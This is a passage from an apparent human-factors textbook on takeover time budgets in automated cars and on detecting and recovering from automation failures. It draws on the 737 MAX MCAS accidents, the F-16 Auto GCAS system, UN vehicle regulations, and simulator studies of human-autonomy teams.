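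Even this input shows only that the driver has begun to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which people with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can indicate panic, so it is a poor design goal by itself.

### Takeover times in simulators and on roads

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They analyzed 520 average takeover times, each for a group of drivers in one experimental condition. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the range was 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because these are group averages, individual drivers must have varied even more. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry.

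Francesca Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data. Weighting the manufacturers equally would give an average of at least 1.4 seconds, so most of the cases must have come from the faster ones.

The drivers on the road were probably much better prepared, because manufacturers recorded these takeovers while testing their cars, and test drivers expect to intervene and are paid to watch the road. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their data and estimated that drivers who had to monitor the road took over in 1.62 seconds, while drivers who could look away took 2.15 seconds in otherwise similar conditions. People in a simulator may also feel too safe to rush. Neither average describes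 an owner who gets an unexpected request after watching a film for an hour on a real motorway.

The mean takeover time is a poor design value because takeover times are right-skewed. Nobody can respond in much less than half a second, most people respond within a few seconds, and a few take far longer. A time budget equal to the mean would run out before a large minority of drivers had started to act. Published means can also be too low because researchers often have to leave out drivers who never responded. Collisions depend on these slow or absent responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

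### What makes people slower

Some of the 129 studies compared two conditions directly. On average, takeover took longer in these cases:

| Slower condition | Compared with | Extra seconds | Five studies or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that people can only see | Request with sound or vibration | 1.41 | Yes |
| Longer time budget | Shorter time budget | 1.35 | No |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | Not holding one | 1.33 | No |
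| Eyes closed | Alert, with nothing else to do | 1.19 | Yes |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 | No |
| No request, so the driver must notice the event | Request | 0.58 | No |
| Request that comes as a surprise | Request the driver can anticipate | 0.54 | Yes |
| Other traffic | Empty road | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hands-free visual task | No other task | 0.29 | No |

Designers can make use of the difference between holding a device and looking at a fixed screen, because they can mount the screen in the car. The statistical model, which allows for other differences between studies, gives a smaller estimate of 0.56 seconds for the delay from holding a device. Age had no consistent effect, although most of the studies that tested it compared people several decades apart in age. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they could wait.

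The effect of experience makes these results harder to apply. In most of the experiments, each person took over several times within an hour or so, whereas an owner may go weeks between requests and so may respond more as participants did in their slower first trial.

People also take longer to take over when they have more time, because they use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they steer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to, and takeover time reflects both. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget, so a designer cannot look it up as a fixed human requirement.

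### Adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time

Many experiments have given drivers 7 seconds to take back control, and Mercedes-Benz gave them 10 seconds in a car it sold. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend anything from 5 to 15 seconds. They tested different people in different situations, and some judged the time allowed by safety and others by drivers' preference. One study found 7 seconds suitable at speeds between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

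Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car set a new budget for each handover:

- time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The car might predict a longer takeover time in heavy traffic or when the driver is holding a phone. The designer chooses the buffer, which is the time left after the takeover, in advance, partly to cover errors in the prediction. In the studies compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended time therefore came after the driver starts to act, although researchers have put more effort into predicting how long the driver takes to start.

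The proposal has to deal with the fact that the budget affects the takeover time. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds when they had 5 seconds and in 2.89 seconds when they had 7:

- 5 − 2.10 = 2.90 seconds of buffer
- 7 − 2.89 = 4.11 seconds of buffer

Two extra seconds of warning gave drivers only 1.2 extra seconds for the manoeuvre. If a car's design didn't account for this, drivers would have a smaller buffer than the designers intended.

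### The simulator experiment in Delft

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator to find out how large the buffer should be. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash, it beeped three times and prompted the driver to take over, change lanes and pass the crash. Each driver did this in nine scenarios, which combined three levels of traffic with three levels of memory-task difficulty.

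No drivers crashed, but in heavier traffic they came closer to a collision, braked and steered harder, felt less safe and less satisfied, and wanted more time. Harder memory tasks had fewer effects, but they also shortened the time to collision. Results were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds, when drivers braked most gently and their worry about an accident was close to its lowest.

The time budget was always 7 seconds, so the drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were those who had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been more skilful or had an easier scenario, so these results do not show that giving a driver a 5-second buffer causes a good takeover. The experiment also could not test whether a buffer of 8 seconds would have been better than one of 6, because no buffer could be longer than 7. An earlier study by Li and colleagues compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds,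 and its results favoured 4.

After each takeover, drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Liang and colleagues used their answers to derive a rule: if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. The rule predicted drivers' preferred time with an average error 13% smaller than the fixed 7 seconds did. But drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have done better.

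The rule also has an odd step in it:

- predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds: 3.0 + 6.35 = 9.35 seconds
- predicted takeover time of 3.1 seconds: 3.1 + 5.30 = 8.40 seconds

A slightly slower driver would get almost a second less. A smooth formula would avoid this drop, and one fits Liang and colleagues' data well, putting the preferred time budget at 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time. They acknowledge that no driver has yet used a car that adjusts its budget in this way.

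### An average driver and a slow one

In one of the experiments in the review, young drivers in heavy traffic took over in 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. For a slow driver, a designer might take a value two standard deviations above the mean:

- 3.52 + 2 × 1.17 = 5.86 seconds

| | Average driver | Slow driver |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 3.52 s | 5.86 s |
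| Buffer left from a 7-second budget | 3.48 s | 1.14 s |
| Buffer left from a 10-second budget | 6.48 s | 4.14 s |
| Budget under the Delft rule | 8.82 s | 11.16 s |

If the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds, the slow driver needs 9.86 seconds in all. The ratio of time required to time available is 1.4 with a 7-second budget and 0.99 with a 10-second one. A 7-second budget is slightly too short even for the average driver, who needs 7.52 seconds.

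The skew means more drivers respond very late. If takeover times followed a symmetrical bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, about 0.15% of drivers would still not have acted after 7 seconds. If they followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, the figure would be about 1.1%, roughly seven times as many.

Giving the driver more time requires a car that can detect hazards from further away. At 100 km/h, a car covers 194 metres in 7 seconds and 310 metres in 11.16. If its sensors can recognise a crashed vehicle only 200 metres ahead, no improvement to the beep will give the slow driver enough time. The designers would have to choose better sensors, a lower top speed, or a car that can avoid the crash without the driver. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or warnings sent from other vehicles, rather than new kinds of takeover request.

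### When a budget is too long

Liang and colleagues describe driver performance as an upside-down U when plotted against the time budget. Drivers do badly with too little time, improve as the budget grows, and eventually do slightly worse again. A driver who gets a request to take over long before anything seems wrong may take it for a false alarm or go back to a film. In one study of two-stage warnings, drivers with 9 seconds between the stages paid more attention to their other activity than those with 7.

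The left side of the U is much better supported than the right. The curve is a sketch of how the findings might fit together, and nobody has measured it as a whole. The decline on the right mainly concerns comfort and efficiency, since Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high. Results in the studies they review differ on where the decline begins. In one study, which tested time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was acceptable, while older drivers in another preferred 45 seconds to 15.

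Much of the disagreement may come from treating all handovers alike. Drivers approaching their motorway exit can make good use of a minute's notice, because they understand what is coming and can finish what they are doing. A minute's notice of an obstacle they cannot see yet could confuse them. A car could give an early notice that requires no action, then a later request to take over. A designer should test both with people who have not practised immediately beforehand.

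### Detecting whether a driver is ready

A car that adjusts the time budget must estimate takeover time before it makes the request. Liang and colleagues compared the information it could use. Researchers have repeatedly confirmed the value of data about the traffic, the automation's own state, and the driver's contact with the wheel and pedals. Cameras that track the driver's gaze are promising but can fail in poor light or when something blocks the view. Devices that measure heart activity are less proven and are sensitive to movement.

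In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), 38 drivers in a simulator were asked to take over because a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed vehicle was blocking a lane. Before the request, they had been holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing no other task. The researchers recorded heart activity, sweating and blood flow in the front of the brain.

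The type of hazard affected how long drivers took to deal with it far more than their earlier activity did. From the first control input until the hazard was behind them or the car had stopped, drivers took about 15.1 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crash. Part of this difference comes from the scenarios, since the pedestrian moved and then stopped in the road. Conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to the time. A manoeuvre can therefore last about 15 seconds after a driver has formally taken over.

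The measures of the drivers' state did not follow a simple pattern. Drivers rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than those after doing nothing. They also had fewer bursts of sweating during the memory task and the conversation, but this may reflect shorter periods rather than greater calm, since the number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly. The researchers had to discard nine people's brain recordings because they had collected them incorrectly.

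For now, a car can probably predict takeover time better from the road ahead and whether the driver is holding something than from the driver's pulse. Driver monitoring still helps in the extreme cases that matter most for safety. A camera can detect that the driver's eyes have been closed for a while, even if it can't predict takeover time to the nearest half second, and the car can then wake the driver or stop before it reaches a limit.

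### The rules for automated cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* is the main international rule now in force for such cars. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle standards. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describes as performing the driving task on motorway-type roads. It took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

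The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car must slow down and stop by itself, but it may not normally begin to do so until at least 10 seconds after the demand. It may start at once after a severe failure. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to wait for the driver and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, with moderate braking of 4 m/s², this takes:

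- 278 metres during the 10-second wait
- 96 metres to stop
- 374 metres in all

A map can easily give this much notice of an exit, but sensors may not give it for an obstacle. The car must therefore handle an imminent collision itself instead of leaving it to the driver.

Two other requirements fit the research well. The car must switch off any built-in display the driver is using for something else as soon as it issues the demand, as UNECE explains in an amendment. If the driver merely takes hold of the wheel, the system may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze.

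On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. They also cover Level 3 cars. There are two texts, and neither binds anyone yet:

- **UN Regulation No. 185** will bind the countries that apply it. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.
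- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26** is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether to turn it into law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

Under both, a manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, mainly through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the global text sets no single performance threshold. A manufacturer would presumably have to justify its time budget with evidence about drivers, including those who are slow to take over. This is more flexible than a fixed number of seconds, but it depends on how critically the authorities examine the evidence.

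Under the new rules, the car must still cope if the person does not respond. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the system must check whether the person is ready before it transfers control. Without a response, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop. The details may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments.

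### Why the machine should be able to stop by itself

No time budget is long enough for a driver who has fainted. Suppose drivers never respond to one request in 1,000, and a large fleet makes 100,000 requests a day. A hundred cars a day would then reach the limits of their automation with nobody in control. Lengthening the budget from 10 to 20 seconds would help slow drivers but would not reduce that number.

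If the car can reach a safe stop on its own, a short time budget causes more unnecessary stops instead of more crashes, so designers can choose the budget largely for comfort and convenience. They also don't need an accurate prediction of each driver's takeover time, which current sensors cannot provide.

Stopping is not always safe. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard, particularly at night or just beyond a bend, so if a person can drive on to the next exit, that is often better. Pulling onto the hard shoulder reduces this risk, but the car must be able to detect traffic beside and behind it to change lanes.

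Another objection to an automatic stop is that a car that requests help has reached its limit and may not be able to stop properly either. This is a serious problem if the stop depends on the component that has failed. But keeping to a lane and braking is easier than driving through roadworks, and a backup sensor and a second braking circuit may be enough for it. Engineers have to include these in the vehicle from the start. Neither objection justifies relying on the driver alone, because a car without a fallback will keep moving towards the hazard if nobody responds.

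### Aircraft and control rooms

The division into takeover time and buffer applies to any planned handover, as does the advice to design for slow responses, but the figures in seconds do not. Drivers in these experiments mostly had to avoid one visible obstacle with controls they had used for years. In a control room, the hard part is usually finding out what is wrong. An operator might acknowledge an alarm in 3 seconds, spend four minutes working out which valve has failed, and close it in 30 seconds. The driving definition could put the takeover time at 3 seconds, which would be badly misleading. For a plant, it would be better to measure takeover time up to the point when the operator takes the first correct action or can correctly say what state the process is in.

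Airline crews have some advantages over drivers because they train for handovers and one pilot can fly while the other investigates. But an aircraft cannot pull over, so its fallback has to be something like holding a safe height and heading until the crew is ready. A plant can often shut itself down, which is closer to a car's safe stop, although a shutdown is expensive and can create new hazards.

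The driving evidence is one more reason to add a sound or vibration to any request on the display of the fighter pilot with several uncrewed aircraft. It also suggests mounting the display instead of having the pilot hold a tablet, though this needs testing in a cockpit, where pilots wear gloves and turn hard. If the pilot does not answer in time, the uncrewed aircraft could hold its fire and fly to an agreed waiting point. Holding fire is risky when the target is about to shoot, just as stopping is risky on a motorway.

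In some tasks, such as the last seconds of a landing in a strong crosswind, the machine cannot reach a safe state alone. Asking the pilot to take over at that point is too late to be useful. The designer has to move the decision earlier, while the aircraft can still climb away, or keep the pilot's hands and attention on the task throughout.

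## Detecting errors and recovering from them

A driver who hears a takeover request knows that something needs attention. Many failures come without a request, because the machine has not detected them or has misidentified them. Somebody then has to notice the problem before they can start to solve it, and the time they have to respond is already passing.

### Five stages before harm

Recovery has five stages, and a designer can shorten each of them in different ways. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft's navigation drifts, so that it flies towards the path of a friendly tanker and would reach it 40 seconds after the drift began. With invented times, the recovery might look like this:

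| Stage | What happens | Seconds, no alert | Seconds, prompt alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The pilot notices that the aircraft is in the wrong place | 25 | 2 |
| Diagnosing | The pilot compares its reported position with radar | 12 | 12 |
| Choosing | The pilot decides to send it to a safe height | 4 | 4 |
| Acting | The pilot gives the order | 3 | 3 |
| System response | The aircraft climbs clear | 8 | 8 |
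| Total | | 52 | 29 |

Recovery succeeds only if these times add up to less than the time until harm:

- detecting + diagnosing + choosing + acting + system response < time until harm

With the alert, detection and recovery take 29 seconds, which is within the 40-second limit, so the aircraft avoids the tanker. Without it, they take 52 seconds, which is too long. Both times are counted from the start of the fault, so an alert that sounded 15 seconds into the drift would raise the total from 29 seconds to 44, also over the limit.

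The stages need not happen in this order. A pilot could command the aircraft to climb as soon as anything looks odd and work out the cause afterwards, which makes sense when one safe action works for many faults. Acting early can also delay the harm, leaving more time for diagnosis. Engineers can usually calculate how long the last stage takes quite accurately from the machine's physics, but they have to measure the other stages by testing people.

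### Slips, faults and misunderstandings

Diagnosis takes longer when a person suspects the wrong kind of problem. Four kinds are worth distinguishing:

| What went wrong | Example | What the pilot has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Human slip | The pilot means to recall one aircraft and selects another | The order went to the wrong aircraft |
| Error by the automation | The software attaches the label "hostile" to a friendly aircraft | The label is wrong |
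| Fault in the controlled process | An uncrewed aircraft is leaking fuel | The equipment is failing, even if the software is compensating |
| Misunderstanding between person and machine | The pilot expects the aircraft to wait for approval, but it is in a mode that does not require it | Each is working from a different assumption |

Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson, who reported the nuclear simulator experiments, proposed a more detailed classification in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond to it. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, summarise the three categories of failure that automation brings about:

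- **Elementary automation failures:** a single automated component stops working or works badly.
- **Systemic automation failures:** equipment, logic and functions interact badly, even if each does what its designers intended.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns:** the automation's design does not fit the way people work, for example because it has hidden modes.

Slips and misconceptions by people and organisations form a fourth category. An automation error can be elementary or systemic. A leak or a stuck valve is not itself an automation failure, but it can become part of a systemic one if the automation masks it or continues normal operation despite it.

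Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, objects to treating human slips separately, since people may misunderstand a machine because of its design, its name or poor training. Van Paassen and colleagues prefer to sort failures by mechanism, with one category for situations that designers did not foresee. When a 737 MAX lost a door plug in flight in 2024, a device opened the cockpit door automatically, as intended after a loss of cabin pressure, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) focuses instead on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed and an accident still follows.

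These disagreements matter more to theorists than to a design team, which mainly needs to include every kind of failure in its tests. If the only failure a team simulates is the automation switching off, it will not learn how a crew copes with automation that gives wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty.

### Why silent failures are the hardest

When a machine fails without raising an alarm, someone has to look in the right place and recognise the failure. A pilot who checks each uncrewed aircraft every 40 seconds will first look at a failing one an average of 20 seconds after the failure begins, and at most 40 seconds after. The pilot may miss the failure on that first look, because early signs are often small and, as Bainbridge warned, automation can hide them by compensating. If the display and the automation use the same faulty sensor, comparing them will not reveal the fault either.

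In 2009 an altimeter on a Turkish Airlines 737 approaching Amsterdam wrongly indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the power, as it should just before touchdown, while the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path. The loss of power looked normal at first because the crew was already slowing down to land. They noticed the low speed too late to prevent a crash, and nine people died. In van Paassen and colleagues' scheme this is a systemic failure, in which several automated functions interfere with each other.

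A failure can also set off many alarms without showing what caused it. The crew then knows immediately that something is wrong, but may spend the remaining time on the wrong problem.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

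Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the company based its assumptions about pilots on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft designs. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately re-trim to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training.

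The company tested this with pilots in a simulator. But the test team moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so the pilots had only one problem to solve. In the real failures, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit.

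Three crews faced this combination:

- **Lion Air, 28 October 2018.** The crew noticed the automatic trimming and switched off the electric trim. The captain switched it on again, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, which may have helped.
- **Lion Air, 29 October 2018.** A different crew flew the same aircraft with a similar fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The crew countered it each time but did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died.
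- **Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019.** The crew discussed the switches and apparently turned off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, somebody used the electric trim again briefly, so the switches must have been back on. MCAS activated five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

The second Lion Air crew acted quickly and repeatedly without diagnosing the cause, which gained them several minutes but did not end the emergency. The Ethiopian crew seem to have diagnosed it but could not return the aircraft to a stable state. Boeing had assumed that recovery was nearly one step, from noticing the movement to carrying out the procedure. Investigators for a US House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway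 stabiliser in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. Its seven recommendations to the FAA included reassessing the MAX and other airliners taking all possible alerts into account, developing sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and requiring diagnostic tools that show crews what to do first. The NTSB's chairman said there was a gap between the assumptions and what the crews experienced, and stressed that the board had not analysed the pilots' own actions.

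At the time, the relevant FAA guidance was a 1988 advisory circular, which the FAA replaced with AC 25.1309-1B in August 2024. If a safety assessment relies on the crew, the manufacturer should now verify that pilots will recognise the signs of the failure and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. This is the right thing to check, but the circular leaves much of the method to the manufacturer. A simulator test that again left out the underlying fault could still make the pilots' response look reliable.

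In 2020, Congress required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions. Two years later it exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX in exchange for other changes, such as a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

Boeing also changed MCAS itself. According to van Paassen and colleagues, it now stays inactive if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and it activates only once for each high reading. They also point out that anyone watching the sensor on the accident flights would have suspected it, because it indicated a stall while the aircraft climbed and accelerated normally. The original software could not compare the sensor's reading with the aircraft's motion.

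### A system that acts at the last moment

The F-16 fighter has software that takes control from the pilot to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

The US Air Force first tried to prevent ground collisions with warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain why these did not work well enough. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when the pilot had the situation under control, and pilots learned to ignore it. Other pilots missed it because they were overloaded or had lost consciousness. Extra training did not prevent the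 collisions either.

If an aircraft is losing 200 metres of height a second and its pilot needs two seconds to react, a warning has to sound 400 metres above where an automatic system would need to pull up. Fighter pilots often dive through those 400 metres on purpose. An automatic system does not need to intervene there, and it can still save the aircraft when it is too late for the pilot to do so.

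The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It reduces the terrain ahead to a profile of its highest points. When the predicted path touches this profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

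Its designers worked from three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision might break either of the first two rules, the system makes itself inactive. It may seem odd to rank a pilot's convenience above a pilot's life, but pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they use it on only 60% of flights. Another prevents 90% and stays on for 95% of flights. If all flights are equally dangerous, the share of crashes each version prevents is:

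- 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59
- 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86

The designers also had to find out what pilots would count as interference. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. Their anxiety ratings afterwards showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. This gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the short period between when pilots would no longer object to an automatic recovery and when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground rather than time, but a height that is comfortable in level flight can be fatal in a steep dive.

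Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said that the absence of false activations mattered most to their trust. They also liked that the manoeuvre was one they would have flown themselves, and that two arrows on the display moved together as an activation approached. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use these arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, and so use up the safety margin.

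The F-16 fleet began to receive the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. In AOPA's *automation saves another pilot*, Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, said that pilots' early resistance reversed within weeks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, possibly because the totals come from different dates. Air Combat Command describes a case in which a student had passed out and was less than four seconds from the ground when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. An alert could not have helped him because he was unable to complete even the first stage of recovery.

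Each of these saves is convincing because the flight recordings show where the aircraft was heading. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent and how often it activated unnecessarily.

### What the two systems can teach a designer

Auto GCAS and the original MCAS both move an aircraft's nose without the pilot's approval, so the amount of automation doesn't explain why Auto GCAS saved lives while MCAS led to deaths. They differed in what happened when their information was wrong. Auto GCAS monitors the health of its own components and does nothing if they are unreliable. The original MCAS acted repeatedly on data from one sensor and relied on the crew to stop it.

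The designers of Auto GCAS and MCAS also treated pilots' behaviour differently. The Auto GCAS team measured when pilots pull up and designed the system around those measurements. Boeing started with a standard assumption about pilots' behaviour and tested it in conditions that were too easy. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the hazard classification stayed the same.

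This supports early attention to people, but "early" has to mean early in the design of the function, not the aircraft, because engineers added Auto GCAS to a fighter that had been in service for decades. The fighter's older design still limited what they could do. About 1,400 F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to update, so Griffin and colleagues had to design a hybrid computer with digital modules in its spare slots.

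Two cases cannot show how often such design work succeeds, especially when we chose them because we knew their outcomes. The problem Auto GCAS addresses is also easier, because terrain can be mapped in advance and does not move. Its development took about 30 years, partly because the necessary hardware was too expensive in the late 1990s. People also die while a programme proceeds slowly and carefully, although accident reports will not list the delay as a cause. Skoog recalled meeting the families of pilots who had died in accidents that the team knew how to prevent.

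### Five ways to make recovery possible

Returning to the aircraft that drifts towards a tanker, a designer has five main choices:

| Choice | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the error | The aircraft checks its position with a second sensor | Extra equipment, and no clear answer when two sensors disagree |
| Widen the time window | The aircraft stays further from the tanker | A more spread-out, less useful formation |
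| Recover automatically | The aircraft climbs by itself if the tanker is too close | Unnecessary climbs, and a new way for the software to go wrong |
| Allow undo | The pilot can restore the previous route with one command | Useless for effects that nobody can reverse |
| Fall back to a reduced mode | The aircraft holds its fire and circles at a safe height | Lost capability, and one more mode for the pilot to know about |

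The time condition rules out some of these options. If only 10 seconds remain when the drift begins and the aircraft needs 8 of them to climb, the pilot has 2 seconds to react. The recovery must then be automatic, or the aircraft must fly further away. With 40 seconds, a good alert may be enough.

Preventing an error removes the need to recover from it, but a barrier can also block the right action in an emergency. The designers of the *John S. McCain*'s backup steering mode left out the confirmation step for this reason. The safeguard in the revised MCAS also removes some function, since the system provides no help when its sensors disagree.

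Sounding an alert earlier gives operators more time to recover from an error and is inexpensive to build, but it causes more false alarms, as the F-16's warnings showed. Adding physical distance or lowering speed is a more dependable way to gain time, although a commander may later give up that margin to get more out of the same aircraft.

Undo works best for slips, because the person usually knows what they meant to do. It is less useful after a misunderstanding, because the person may repeat the order. A reduced mode suits faults that nobody has diagnosed yet, as long as it does not rely on the faulty part. Designers can add an undo command in a software update, but they should decide on second sensors and formation spacing during concept design.

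### Interrupting a machine without switching it off

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls for "intervention interfaces" that let a person correct a machine briefly before it continues. An intervention changes the system's behaviour only for a limited time or in one case, whereas an emergency stop ends the whole process and reconfiguration changes the system permanently.

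Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it with little effort while children walk past. Taking over the steering for a while requires more attention. The driver could also tell the car to turn further away from an obstacle this time, which requires some understanding of how the car makes its decisions. For a fighter pilot, the equivalents would be to hold one uncrewed aircraft where it is, to direct it by hand, or to increase its minimum distance from the tanker for the rest of the engagement. Under time pressure, a busy pilot can probably manage only the hold reliably.

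According to Herrmann, a good interface shows the possible interventions and lets people start, end and revise them quickly. People must also be able to tell when the machine has taken over again. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, for example, but it resumed after five seconds without any alert. The second Lion Air crew interrupted it this way more than 20 times, with no indication that each interruption was temporary.

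Herrmann's work is conceptual and does not test whether such interfaces speed up recovery. Herrmann also treats intervention as an exception, and argues that a system needs to be replaced or reconfigured if people have to step in repeatedly.

### Measuring recovery

To measure recovery, researchers inject a failure into a simulation at a known time and record when people notice it and when the system is safe again. They should inject the cause of the failure and let the symptoms follow. Boeing's simulator test did not do this. Researchers also need to define noticing, for example as the first remark about the problem or the first action that makes sense only if the person has seen it. Counting false detections prevents a crew that suspects everything from scoring well.

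An average recovery time leaves out crews that never recover, just as an average takeover time leaves out drivers who never respond. Suppose six of ten crews recover in 40 seconds on average, and the other four have not recovered when the simulation ends at 120 seconds. Reporting that 60% recovered within 120 seconds, and how that share grew over time, is more informative than reporting the 40-second average.

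In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues measured the recovery of 22 teams that flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photographed ground targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text. In this Wizard of Oz study, a trained experimenter with a restricted vocabulary played the pilot, which the other two believed was a computer program.

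During ten 40-minute missions, the experimenters made some displays fail and made the "synthetic" pilot give false information or take wrong actions. They used the times of the messages to calculate two scores, one for how long the team took to work out a new way of doing the task and one for how long it took to carry it out. Each score is the time taken as a share of the mission's 2,400 seconds, so a team that needed 120 seconds to find a solution and 60 to carry it out would score 0.05 and 0.025.

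Teams recovered better from display failures than from failures of the synthetic pilot. Demir and colleagues suggest that the pilot's odd behaviour was harder to recognise as a failure, and that people trusted it too much and themselves too little. Cooke adds that teams got around a broken display by telling each other the missing information. When the synthetic pilot failed, all they could do was repeat the request, and many gave up and went on to the next target. Some thought they must be at fault, because an artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than a beginner.

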